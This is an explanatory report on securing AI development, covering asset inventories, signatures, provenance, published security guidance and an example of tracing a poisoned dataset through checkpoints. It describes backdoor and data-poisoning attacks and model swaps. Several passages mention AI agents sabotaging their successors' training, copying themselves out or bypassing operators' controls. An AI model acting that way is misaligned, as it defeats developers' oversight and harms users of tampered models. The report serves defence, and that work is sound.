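# Secure Development of AI Models: Asset Management, Binary Authorisation and Hardware Procurement

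## What a model developer has to protect, and the basic tools

Secure development of an AI model means keeping tampered code, data and hardware out of the process that makes the model, and limiting which programs can read or change it. Most of the methods come from ordinary software engineering, where companies have long wanted to be sure that their servers run the code their engineers wrote and reviewed. Asset management records what needs protection and where it is. Just before a program runs, binary authorisation checks that it has the origin and approvals a policy requires. Hardware procurement covers how the developer chooses, buys and inspects its machines. At least one frontier developer's safety policy groups these controls as "lifecycle security".

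An AI model fits awkwardly into this scheme because programmers write only the program that trains it. That program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to fit a large body of data. Much of the difficulty of securing models arises because a reviewer can't work out what a model does by reading its weights, as they could by reading a program's code.

### One project, from servers to release

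A developer setting out to train a large language model might begin by buying servers. The expensive parts are the accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training, but each server also has ordinary processors, network cards and a management controller. Nearly all of these run firmware, low-level software that comes with the device and starts before the operating system. Whoever controls the firmware can interfere with whatever loads afterwards, so the developer depends on other people's code before its engineers write any of their own.

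A model developer also has to protect its programs. The engineers' own source code is a small part of these, and it relies on third-party packages, including machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, libraries that pass data between accelerators, and drivers. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those depend on, the total is 11,508, or roughly 392 million lines of code. The stack covers the stages from data collection to serving users, so a training cluster alone would need less of it, but a frontier developer would also have its own private code.

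Developers usually pack these programs into container images, each of which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. An image might hold the training script, a fixed version of PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries. Images often build on other images. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when NVIDIA patches a shared base image, the environment of every training and serving job that inherits from it changes at once, and that no single manifest lists everything in the finished image.

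Configurations are short text files that are easy to overlook. They set the learning rate, the order of the steps, and which data sources feed which dataset. Changing a routing rule in the data pipeline can alter the mix of training data even if the sources and training code stay the same.

The data includes raw text from web crawls and purchased collections, the cleaned and filtered corpus, and the human labels and preference rankings used for later tuning. There is also a tokenizer, the file that determines how text is split into the units the model processes. Outside sources change without notice or version numbers, so the developer's own copy and notes are the only record of what the model learned from.

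The training run reads all of this and writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, often with the optimiser state needed to resume after a crash. Logs, scores and records of settings accumulate alongside them. If these records are lost, the developer cannot recover them by training again. In floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and GPUs do not always add in the same order, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end in different weights. The developer also derives other files from a checkpoint: fine-tuned versions, small adapter files that fit only one exact base checkpoint, and quantised copies that store each number less precisely to make serving cheaper. An attacker could steal any of these files or hide a change in them.

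At release, the developer must also protect the final weights, the prompt templates and serving settings used with them, and the signing keys, which are secret numbers the developer uses to mark software and models as its own. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices for leading AI developers, includes some assets that a software engineer might overlook, such as prompts, user feedback and assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities and failure modes. Such assessments would show an attacker where the model is weak.

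A model developer's assets include the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. As a measure of its value, they report that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of it can leak in conversation, and file-based controls protect only the parts that are written down.

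### Theft and tampering

Someone can copy one of these assets or change it. Security engineers call the first a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of integrity. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for organisations that build or use AI, likewise has separate entries for model exfiltration and for tampering with a model's deployment.

| Asset | What a thief gains | What a tamperer can do |
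|---|---|---|
| Source code | The developer's methods, and a map of its weaknesses | Add a hidden function that runs across the cluster |
| Third-party packages | Little, since most are public | Reach the developer through a supplier it never inspects |
| Configurations | The training recipe | Change the data mix, or switch off a check |
| Training data | Private or costly collections | Plant examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
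| Checkpoints | An unfinished but often usable model | Swap in a poisoned copy for the run to build on |
| Final weights | The whole model, free of usage limits | Put a model that nobody evaluated in front of users |
| Signing keys | The power to forge approvals | Make machines accept the attacker's key instead |
| Accelerators and firmware | Computing power, and any secrets left on the device | Run code beneath the operating system |

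Theft of the weights gets the most attention because the weights contain the results of all the earlier work. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

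A model that has been tampered with does harm while its owner still has it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A coding model that writes insecure code whenever it meets a trigger phrase would be an example of subversion. Sabotage tends to show up in benchmarks, but an evaluation that never uses the trigger phrase can miss this kind of backdoor. They also describe a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, and they consider digests and signatures on checkpoints the most promising defence.

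Signatures do much less against poisoned training data, the attack route that Banerjee and Aarne rank highest. An attacker can poison the data by planting text on public websites, without entering the developer's systems. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a developer signs its dataset after the crawl, the signature covers the poisoned documents too. Integrity controls detect changes made after a known point, so someone still has to judge what the file contained at that point.

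Recovery is harder too. The UK government suggests that developers be able to roll their assets back to a known safe state. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that weights cannot be inspected or cleaned entry by entry. Rolling back a model therefore requires returning to a checkpoint saved before the contamination, and the developer can identify that checkpoint only if it knows which data was used in training and when.

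An attacker can also steal a model by tampering with a program. Any program that runs or trains a model has to read the weights, and a program that can read them can copy them elsewhere. File permissions do little to prevent this, because they control which accounts can read the weights, not what a program does with them. If an attacker adds a few lines of code to a library that the serving program loads, that code can copy the weights using the program's legitimate account.

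To protect against insiders and organised criminals, RAND advises that even authorised staff should have no direct read access to the weights, since such access "enables trivial copying". Narrower access can also fail. If a function returns one weight per call, someone could copy the whole model by calling it a few hundred billion times. One solution is to treat the code as untrusted and limit how much data leaves the machine. RAND describes a server that accepts any program from approved researchers but outputs at most 400 kilobytes an hour. This is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also advises a wide safety margin, because a compressed copy, or even part of the weights, might be enough for a thief.

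The alternative is to give only reviewed programs access to the weights, which works only if the program that runs is the one that was reviewed. RAND's study of theft therefore recommends keeping a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently comparing the running copies against it. The study does not cover the integrity of the model itself. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg similarly withholds a job's credentials until the job's code passes a check.

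These controls also have to work against people with legitimate access. Google's description of its internal controls, last updated in May 2024, uses the term "insider risk" for both malicious employees and outsiders with an employee's credentials, such as someone who logs in with a researcher's stolen password and starts a job that copies a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne add two less familiar kinds of insider: executives with authority to override security rules, and AI agents that work on the developer's code and could interfere with the training of their successors.

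### Digests and signatures

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If a file contains only the eleven characters `hello world`, its SHA-256 digest begins `b94d27b9`. If the file instead reads `Hello world`, the digest begins `64ec88ca`. In the usual text encoding, `h` and `H` differ by a single bit, yet the two digests look unrelated.

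A developer that records the digest of a terabyte checkpoint on Monday and recomputes it on Friday will detect even one altered byte, although the mismatch won't show where the byte is or who altered it. An attacker could in principle craft a changed file with the original digest, but with no known practical shortcut, this would take around 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files that share a digest is easier, at about 2^128 attempts, but still far out of reach.

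But anyone can compute a digest, because the calculation involves no secret. Suppose the developer keeps the checkpoint and a note of its digest in the same folder. An attacker who can write to that folder can replace the checkpoint, compute the replacement's digest and overwrite the note. Friday's check then passes because the attacker's checkpoint matches the new digest.

A digital signature ties the file to a key that only the signer holds. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. With H for the hash function, signing and checking go like this:

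- signature = Sign(private key, H(file))
- Verify(public key, H(file received), signature) = accept or reject

For example, a release team signs the digest of the final weights, and each server refuses to load weights whose signature does not verify under that team's public key. The attacker in the shared folder can still compute digests but cannot produce a valid signature. The security of this check depends on how well the team guards its private key and how the server obtained the public key.

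A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack against the common practice of signing some parts of a release, such as the weights, but not templates and metadata. The attack worked through the unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have stopped it, but the paper finds that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

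### Records of how something was made

A signature shows who signed a file, but not how the file was made. Provenance is a record of the sources, tools and steps that produced an artifact. For example, it can show that a container image was built from a particular version of the training code with a particular list of packages. In ordinary software, the build system is well placed to produce this record because it turns the source code into something a machine can run. Google runs its build system in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and the system signs a list of sources, dependencies, output digests and build settings. The separation matters because an engineer who could edit the record could falsify an artifact's origin.

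Signed provenance is one kind of build attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact. Another would be a signed statement that a second engineer reviewed the code before the build.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) applies the idea to training. In this proof of concept, users supply data and parameters, a fixed workflow trains the model, and the platform signs a record containing SHA-256 digests of the datasets, models and metrics. Users cannot run their own code, because they might use it to falsify the record during training. This would heavily restrict a frontier laboratory, where changing the training code is a large part of the research.

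Provenance also proves less for a model than for a program. With a reproducible build, an outsider can repeat the build from the same sources and compare digests, and a mismatch exposes tampering. A repeated training run gives different weights even when nobody has tampered with it. As Cesarano and Monperrus argue, a checkpoint's digest therefore authenticates the file but not the process that produced it. An attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with valid provenance records. They propose that others rerun and compare the repeatable steps, such as preprocessing and quantisation, so that only the training step has to rely on attestation. The simpler measure of signing and recording weights and training data does not yet seem to be routine, since *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* still lists it among its recommendations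 for future work.

Device attestation is a signed report from a chip on its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. For example, a server's security chip might report a digest of the firmware, which a key service compares with an approved list before sending the server the key that decrypts the weights. These checks ultimately rely on a component that has to be taken on trust, which engineers call the root of trust.

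### What the evidence can establish

Each kind of evidence about whether these tools work is only partial. Published guidance shows what governments and other bodies ask for, which may be far from what anyone does, and the UK government states that its list doesn't mandate any particular combination of policies. A technical specification shows what a check proves if its assumptions hold, for instance that nobody has stolen the private key. Experiments show what fails under conditions the experimenters chose, but give little indication of how often real attackers try the same thing. Incident reports record what attackers did, but only where somebody noticed and published it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers' disclosures show what developers claimed at the time,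 and outsiders can seldom check those claims.

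## Which controls published guidance asks for at each stage

Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published about a dozen documents recommending security controls for AI developers. Most extend existing advice for ordinary software, and many build on one another.

Much of the advice goes back to the *Secure Software Development Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for producers of any kind of software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led separate work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which later informed a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and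 Systems* (2025). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote guidance on supply chains, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies from outside Australia co-signed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of much stricter rules for developers that expect the most capable states to attack them.

The table groups similar advice by stage, though a developer would need many of these controls at several stages.

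| Stage | Main controls | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out who might attack and how; choose practices to fit the risk; raise security with suppliers early | UK-led guidelines; Booth and colleagues; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Data collection | Hold outside data in isolation and scan it; check digests and signatures; record provenance | Australian Cyber Security Centre; Thiergart and colleagues |
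| Coding | Protect stored code and models; check all source code, including code that an AI wrote; keep a bill of materials | Booth and colleagues; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Training | Accept only signed firmware and drivers; let only signed code reach the most sensitive weights; document what the developer can't track | Australian Cyber Security Centre; Thiergart and colleagues; Booth and colleagues |
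| Release | Publish digests or signatures for model files; keep a registry of approved versions; use file formats that cannot run code | UK-led guidelines; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Operation | Monitor inputs and outputs; install security patches; plan for incidents | UK-led guidelines; Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Retirement | Dispose of models and data securely | ETSI |

Published guidance covers retirement the least. An old checkpoint is as easy to copy as a new one, and its owner may be watching it less closely. ETSI treats the end of a system's life as a separate phase, whereas the UK-led guidelines stop at operation and maintenance.

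### From software to models

NIST sorts its framework into four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice comes with tasks and examples, but NIST does not require any of the examples and describes the framework as a basis for planning, not a checklist. The "protect the software" group aims to keep every component safe from tampering and unauthorised access. A company might do this by checking signatures before programs run, or by tightly controlling who can install software.

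*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a revision proposed in December 2025, adds a practice on improving security processes over time and another on delivering robust, reliable updates. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April its project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

The AI profile by Booth and colleagues supplements version 1.1 of the framework and is hard to understand without it. For example, the framework calls for secure storage of code, and the profile extends this to models, weights, data pipelines and reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

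Tracking versions is harder. Ordinary version control works for the code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights do not exist until training and fine-tuning end, and the developer may be unable to trace everything that went into them. Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply secure practices fully where they can and as far as possible elsewhere, and to document any gaps. For instance, a developer might sign its training script and record that it cannot trace the origin of part of its web data. A customer or auditor would then know what the assurance does not cover, but the record would not make the data safer.

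The profile covers data sourcing through evaluation, and the integration of models into other software, but not deployment or operation. A developer that followed only this document would therefore have no advice on running the servers that answer users' requests, even though those servers hold the weights in memory while the service runs.

President Biden's executive order on AI called for the profile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile among its final publications.

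### Tracking assets from design to disposal

The UK government published *Emerging Processes* in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper covers security alongside other practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Later documents give developers more specific security advice, so the paper is now mainly useful as a record of what the government expected of leading developers at the time.

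The UK-led guidelines followed a month later, endorsed by agencies from 18 countries. Their four parts cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The advice on development includes asset management. Developers should know where their models, data, prompts and logs are, keep versions of them, and be able to restore a known good state after a compromise.

The guidelines also recommend computing digests or signatures for model files and datasets as soon as a model is trained. This protects the finished weights from later changes but does little about tampering during training. If the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne describe happens before the developer computes the digest, the digest will match the attacker's copy.

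In April 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) published a technical specification that brings this kind of advice closer to a list of requirements. Its 13 core principles expand into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* lists the specification's phases as secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. One of the core principles is to identify, track and protect assets.

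In December 2025 ETSI issued an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK-led guidelines and a UK government code of practice. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists AI-specific risks the standard addresses, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Numbered requirements are easier to write into a contract than general advice, because a buyer can ask about each one.

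### Data, models and parts from outside

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its guidance on 16 October 2025, then revised and expanded it with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the UK (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Many readers will know it as an NSA document because the NSA lists it among its own publications, with the date 13 March 2026.

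The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It is meant for buyers as well as developers, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre phrases many risks as questions to ask a supplier, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

Saved models need this attention because some file formats can carry executable code. An attacker can add a few lines of code to such a file, upload it to a model-sharing site and wait for someone to load it. The guidance recommends formats that store only weights, which it says rarely have significant drawbacks. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan. Compressing or fine-tuning the model can break up the hidden code but often reduces performance. A frontier developer that trains its own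 flagship model could still face these attacks if it downloads a smaller model, for example to filter its data.

Some of the advice doesn't transfer well to large training runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests reproducible builds for models, but these work when the build only packages existing files, not when it includes a training run. It also suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and investigating any that behave differently. The guidance acknowledges that this takes more resources, and a developer would struggle to afford it for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

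The guidance recommends quarantining outside data on a dedicated, isolated system until automated tests have scanned it for malicious content and signs of poisoning. It also recommends digests and signatures, with the caveat that these cannot reveal changes made before the source published the data.

A separate data security sheet from May 2025, written by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies abroad, addresses changes to data after collection. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the sheet recommends signing trusted revisions of a dataset and tracking its provenance. If a developer later finds poisoned documents, signed revisions would help it work out which training runs used them.

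Thiergart and colleagues go further on outside data. Their draft requires a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems, and screening of text, images, audio, video and code before anything leaves it. The draft's overview describes both automated detection and human review before release. But the detailed control requires people to review only data that the automated system has flagged or could not process, and allows them to review just a sample of that. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody could read a whole training corpus, but it means that poisoned text the detector misses reaches the internal systems without human review.

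The draft calls the best available detection measures insufficient against sophisticated adversaries and asks developers to fund research on better ones. A developer could comply fully and still train on poisoned data, and the 250-document experiment shows how few malicious documents an attacker needs to get past the screen.

### NIST's unfinished drafts

NIST is also adapting two of its general security documents to AI, but neither has yet produced finished advice for model developers.

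One adaptation is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an "overlay" adjusts it for a particular use by adding instructions or filling in details. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

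The project has five proposed use cases, including one on security controls for AI developers, but NIST has so far published only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. NIST (2026) explains in a request for comments that the outline assumes an organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems.

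The other adaptation starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. Of its three topics, only securing the parts of AI systems is about protecting models; the others are using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

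The draft gives each security outcome a proposed priority of high, moderate or foundational in each of the three areas. NIST (2026) says organisations may change these priorities to suit their own risks and resources. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The project's page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" after the October renaming.

### Levels of attacker

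Most of this guidance leaves developers to decide which attackers they need to stop. RAND's 2024 study instead defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer at each level should be able to stop from stealing its weights.

| RAND level | Attacker | Effort assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | An opportunistic professional | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
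| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between levels are uneven. From level 4 to level 5, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and the attacker gains techniques years ahead of public knowledge. A developer that can stop a criminal gang may therefore need much stronger security to stop a state.

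RAND also identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated how feasible each was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* draws on this work and states that current best practice does not reach level 5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by one of RAND's authors for the US think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the draft standard. The task force began in March 2025 and involves engineers from frontier laboratories, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The draft has six named authors, led by Lisa Thiergart. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA and several people from Anthropic, with a note that being listed does not imply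 agreement with the whole document.

Thiergart and colleagues base their threat model on RAND's top-level attacker, which has about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, several years and a state's existing infrastructure. In their main example, a laboratory is close to automating AI research, and its model would be valuable mostly for the research it does inside the company. They expect an attack on this scale because a rival state would have a strong motive to steal the model or disrupt the work.

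Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary and partial draft. It focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and hardware with the right security features. The aim is for US laboratories to be capable of level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, and lets each organisation choose the actions. The draft applies this control to operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the draft's highest vetting tier.

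The guidance leaves open three questions with large consequences: whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If the links can't, developers would have to move large volumes of data between sites on physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

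The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider. This version has no controls specific to that risk, although many of the defences against states would help. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed part of the problem by issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

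### Who has to comply

Only the European Union's code is backed by a binding duty specific to developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cybersecurity threats. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the legal duty and show how they do so.

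A signatory to the code states a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders and insiders. The code lists measures for reaching that goal, including keeping a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypting those weights, limiting which people and software can access them, and checking training data for signs of tampering. A signatory may replace these with other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code therefore makes an asset inventory, at least of the weights, part of a route to legal compliance.

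NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies, and NIST states that the overlays will be too. Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. Mondaq's law-firm analysis *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a measure of reasonable care.

The UK-led and Australian documents are advice. ETSI's standard is binding on a company only if a law or contract refers to it. A large customer could still require a supplier to follow any of these, and the Australian guidance encourages buyers to put security requirements and audit rights into their contracts. The Security Level 5 draft often uses the word "must" but is not binding.

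### Where the documents disagree

Which controls are sufficient depends on the attacker a developer wants to defend against. NIST's planned overlays start from controls for systems of moderate impact. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base their complete standard on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for classified information. Both projects use the same catalogue of controls, so two developers who follow different projects could both truthfully claim to follow a NIST overlay for AI and have very different levels of security.

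The documents also differ on whether the main danger is theft or tampering. RAND's levels are about stolen weights. The EU code's most detailed measures also protect unreleased weights from copying, although the code includes the check on training data. The Australian guidance gives more space to poisoned data and malicious model files, which fits its audience of organisations that use other people's components. The Security Level 5 draft covers theft, tampering and loss of access, but it would let the rules for buildings depend on whether a developer is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage.

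A control against theft may do nothing to prevent tampering. A tight limit on data leaving a server makes it hard to copy the weights out, but someone can still ruin a training run by introducing a small change. A developer that reached one of RAND's security levels could therefore still be vulnerable to a poisoned dataset.

NIST and the UK-led guidelines mostly describe outcomes, while the Security Level 5 draft names many specific controls. Outcomes suit a wide range of companies and go out of date slowly, but they give an outsider little to check. A specific control, such as requiring two people to approve every operation on the weights, is easy to audit, but it can be wrong for a particular company or become obsolete as its systems change.

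Published guidance differs on code written by AI models. Booth and colleagues treat it the same as human-written code because they assume that developers will evaluate all source code before use. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write and run research experiments faster than people can review them. They would allow this code to run without full human review, provided it stays in a confined environment away from the most sensitive weights. A developer that automates much of its research will struggle to follow both recommendations unless it also automates the evaluation of code.

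### Agreement without measurement

The documents agree on many controls, including knowing what assets an organisation has, checking where components come from and verifying files before using them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the documents were independent. ETSI built on the UK-led guidelines, NIST's overlays will draw on the AI profile by Booth and colleagues, and the Security Level 5 draft takes its levels from RAND and its control text from NIST.

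The guidance also doesn't measure whether developers that adopt a control lose fewer models or catch more tampering. NIST says only that following its framework "should help" reduce vulnerabilities, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the effectiveness of new AI security tools can be hard to verify. RAND's feasibility estimates are expert judgements. They may well be good, since some of the people RAND consulted had seen attacks that never became public, but outsiders can't check the estimates against a record of successful and failed attempts.

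## Keeping an inventory of models, data, code and machines

Most published guidance recommends that developers keep an asset inventory, an up-to-date record of what they must protect, where each item is, who owns it and how sensitive it is. A model developer's inventory changes constantly because one training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, which researchers then copy, fine-tune, compress and delete. The inventory matters most in an emergency, for example when a developer must quickly identify which models were trained on a dataset that someone has tampered with.

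### From discovery to destruction

A developer starts an inventory by searching its storage systems, code repositories and employees' machines and listing what it finds. According to The National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), the NIST draft urges organisations to list models, AI agents, keys, datasets and the permissions of built-in AI tools, and to map how data flows between them. Anything the search misses, such as a checkpoint a researcher left on a temporary disk, gets none of the later protections, and nobody will notice if it disappears.

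Each item then needs an identifier that stays the same when the item is renamed. File names don't work well, since `final_v2` can mean different files on different days. The developer therefore lists each file under a digest of its contents. Without digests, an engineer who finds a checkpoint in an odd place can't easily tell whether it is a copy of a known model or something new. But quantising a checkpoint, or just saving it in another format, produces a file with a different digest, so the inventory must also record which file each one was derived from.

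Every item needs an owner, a person or team that decides who may read it and when to delete it. Files without owners tend to stay forever because nobody feels entitled to remove them.

The owner also classifies the item by how much harm its theft or alteration would do. Without this classification, the flagship model may get the same protection as a test model. A model's classification also depends on its training data. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the US non-profit MITRE, that developers must treat a model as sensitive if it has changed after exposure to sensitive information, since someone may be able to extract that information by querying it. A public model fine-tuned on medical records therefore needs the same protection as the records, even though anyone can download the original.

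The inventory should list every copy of a sensitive file, including backups and the copies on servers that answer users' requests, because a thief needs only the worst-protected one. It must also list the machines and their locations, because knowing which disk holds a checkpoint is little help if nobody knows where the disk is.

With version control, each change creates a new entry and keeps the old one unchanged. If a team overwrites a dataset under the same name, the records of past runs will refer to data that no longer exists, and the team can't return to an earlier state. To roll back a training run, the team needs the old weights, the matching code, configuration and optimiser state, and the run's position in the data.

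Finally, the developer destroys what it no longer needs and records that it did so, but copies missing from the inventory will survive. Encrypting each checkpoint under its own key reduces this problem, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. Destroying the key does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

### A record for one checkpoint

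Suppose a developer trains a base model for 100,000 steps, updating the weights once per step, and saves a checkpoint every 20,000 steps. The record for the third checkpoint might look like this, with invented values and shortened digests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | base-60k |
| Digest | `9f2c61…` |
| Parent checkpoint | base-40k, digest `71ab0e…` |
| Code commit | `c4d8f1…`, run in container image `e05b77…` |
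| Data manifest | `5a90d3…`, a list of 2,140 data files and their digests |
| Training job | Job 4471, steps 40,001 to 60,000, 3–11 May 2026 |
| Storage locations | Training cluster A; encrypted backup at site B |
| Owner | Pre-training team |
| Permitted readers | Job 4471 and the evaluation service; no individual accounts |
| Sensitivity | Highest (unreleased weights) |
| Deletion date | 30 November 2026, unless an investigation is open |

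The code commit identifies the exact version of the source code. The commit, digest, parent, data manifest and job describe how the checkpoint came to exist and should never change, so the developer can sign and lock these entries. The storage locations, readers and deletion date will change, and the developer should log who changes them. The inventory also needs protection, because a thief could use it to find every copy of the weights.

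### Tracing a tampered dataset

In August, a routine scan finds that a file of forum posts no longer matches its digest in the data manifest, because someone has added several hundred documents to it. The data loader, the program that feeds data to the training run, logs the digest of each file it opens, and its log shows that job 4471 opened the altered file at step 53,000. The loader could have stopped the run there if it had compared that digest with the manifest.

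An engineer now works forwards from step 53,000. Every checkpoint the job saved after that point is suspect. The engineer searches for records that list one of these checkpoints as a parent, then for records that list those models as parents, and continues until no more turn up. They also have to search for datasets that any suspect model helped to make.

| Artifact | How the developer made it | Exposure to the altered file | Response |
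|---|---|---|---|
| base-40k | Job 4471, before the altered file | None | Restart from here |
| base-60k, base-80k, base-100k | Job 4471, after the altered file | Direct | Isolate, and keep as evidence |
| chat-1 | Fine-tuned from base-100k | Through its parent | Withdraw |
| chat-1-4bit | Quantised from chat-1 | Through its parent | Withdraw |
| code-1 | Fine-tuned from base-40k | None through its parent | Keep, if its own manifest is clean |
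| small-1 | Trained from scratch on answers written by chat-1 | Through its data | Isolate and test |

Fine-tuning chat-1 on clean data doesn't make it safe. A model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data (*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, 2025), and can inherit backdoors too. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors planted in Qwen and Llama models carried over to fine-tuned versions.

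The model small-1 is easy to miss because it has no parent checkpoint. Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 ways in which one artifact can influence another. A model can be fine-tuned into another model or generate its training data, but it can also filter or label that data, or rate the other model's answers during training. Hong and colleagues traced these links by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 of them, with some artifacts up to nine links away from the finished model. The openly documented OLMo 3 family alone had 681 artifacts and 1,357 links. A developer would want software to trace these links during an incident.

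The latest safe state is base-40k, so the developer has to repeat 60 per cent of the run. If it had saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, it could have restarted from step 50,000. But more frequent checkpoints mean more files to protect, and they fill storage quickly because one with optimiser state can be several times the size of the weights alone. Setting the deletion date for early checkpoints to the end of the run leaves less for a thief to take, but the developer may then have to start again from scratch.

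"Safe" here means only that base-40k was not trained on the altered file. Whoever changed the forum data may also have been able to change checkpoints, so before restarting, the engineer should recompute base-40k's digest and compare it with a record that the attacker could not have edited.

### Bills of materials for AI

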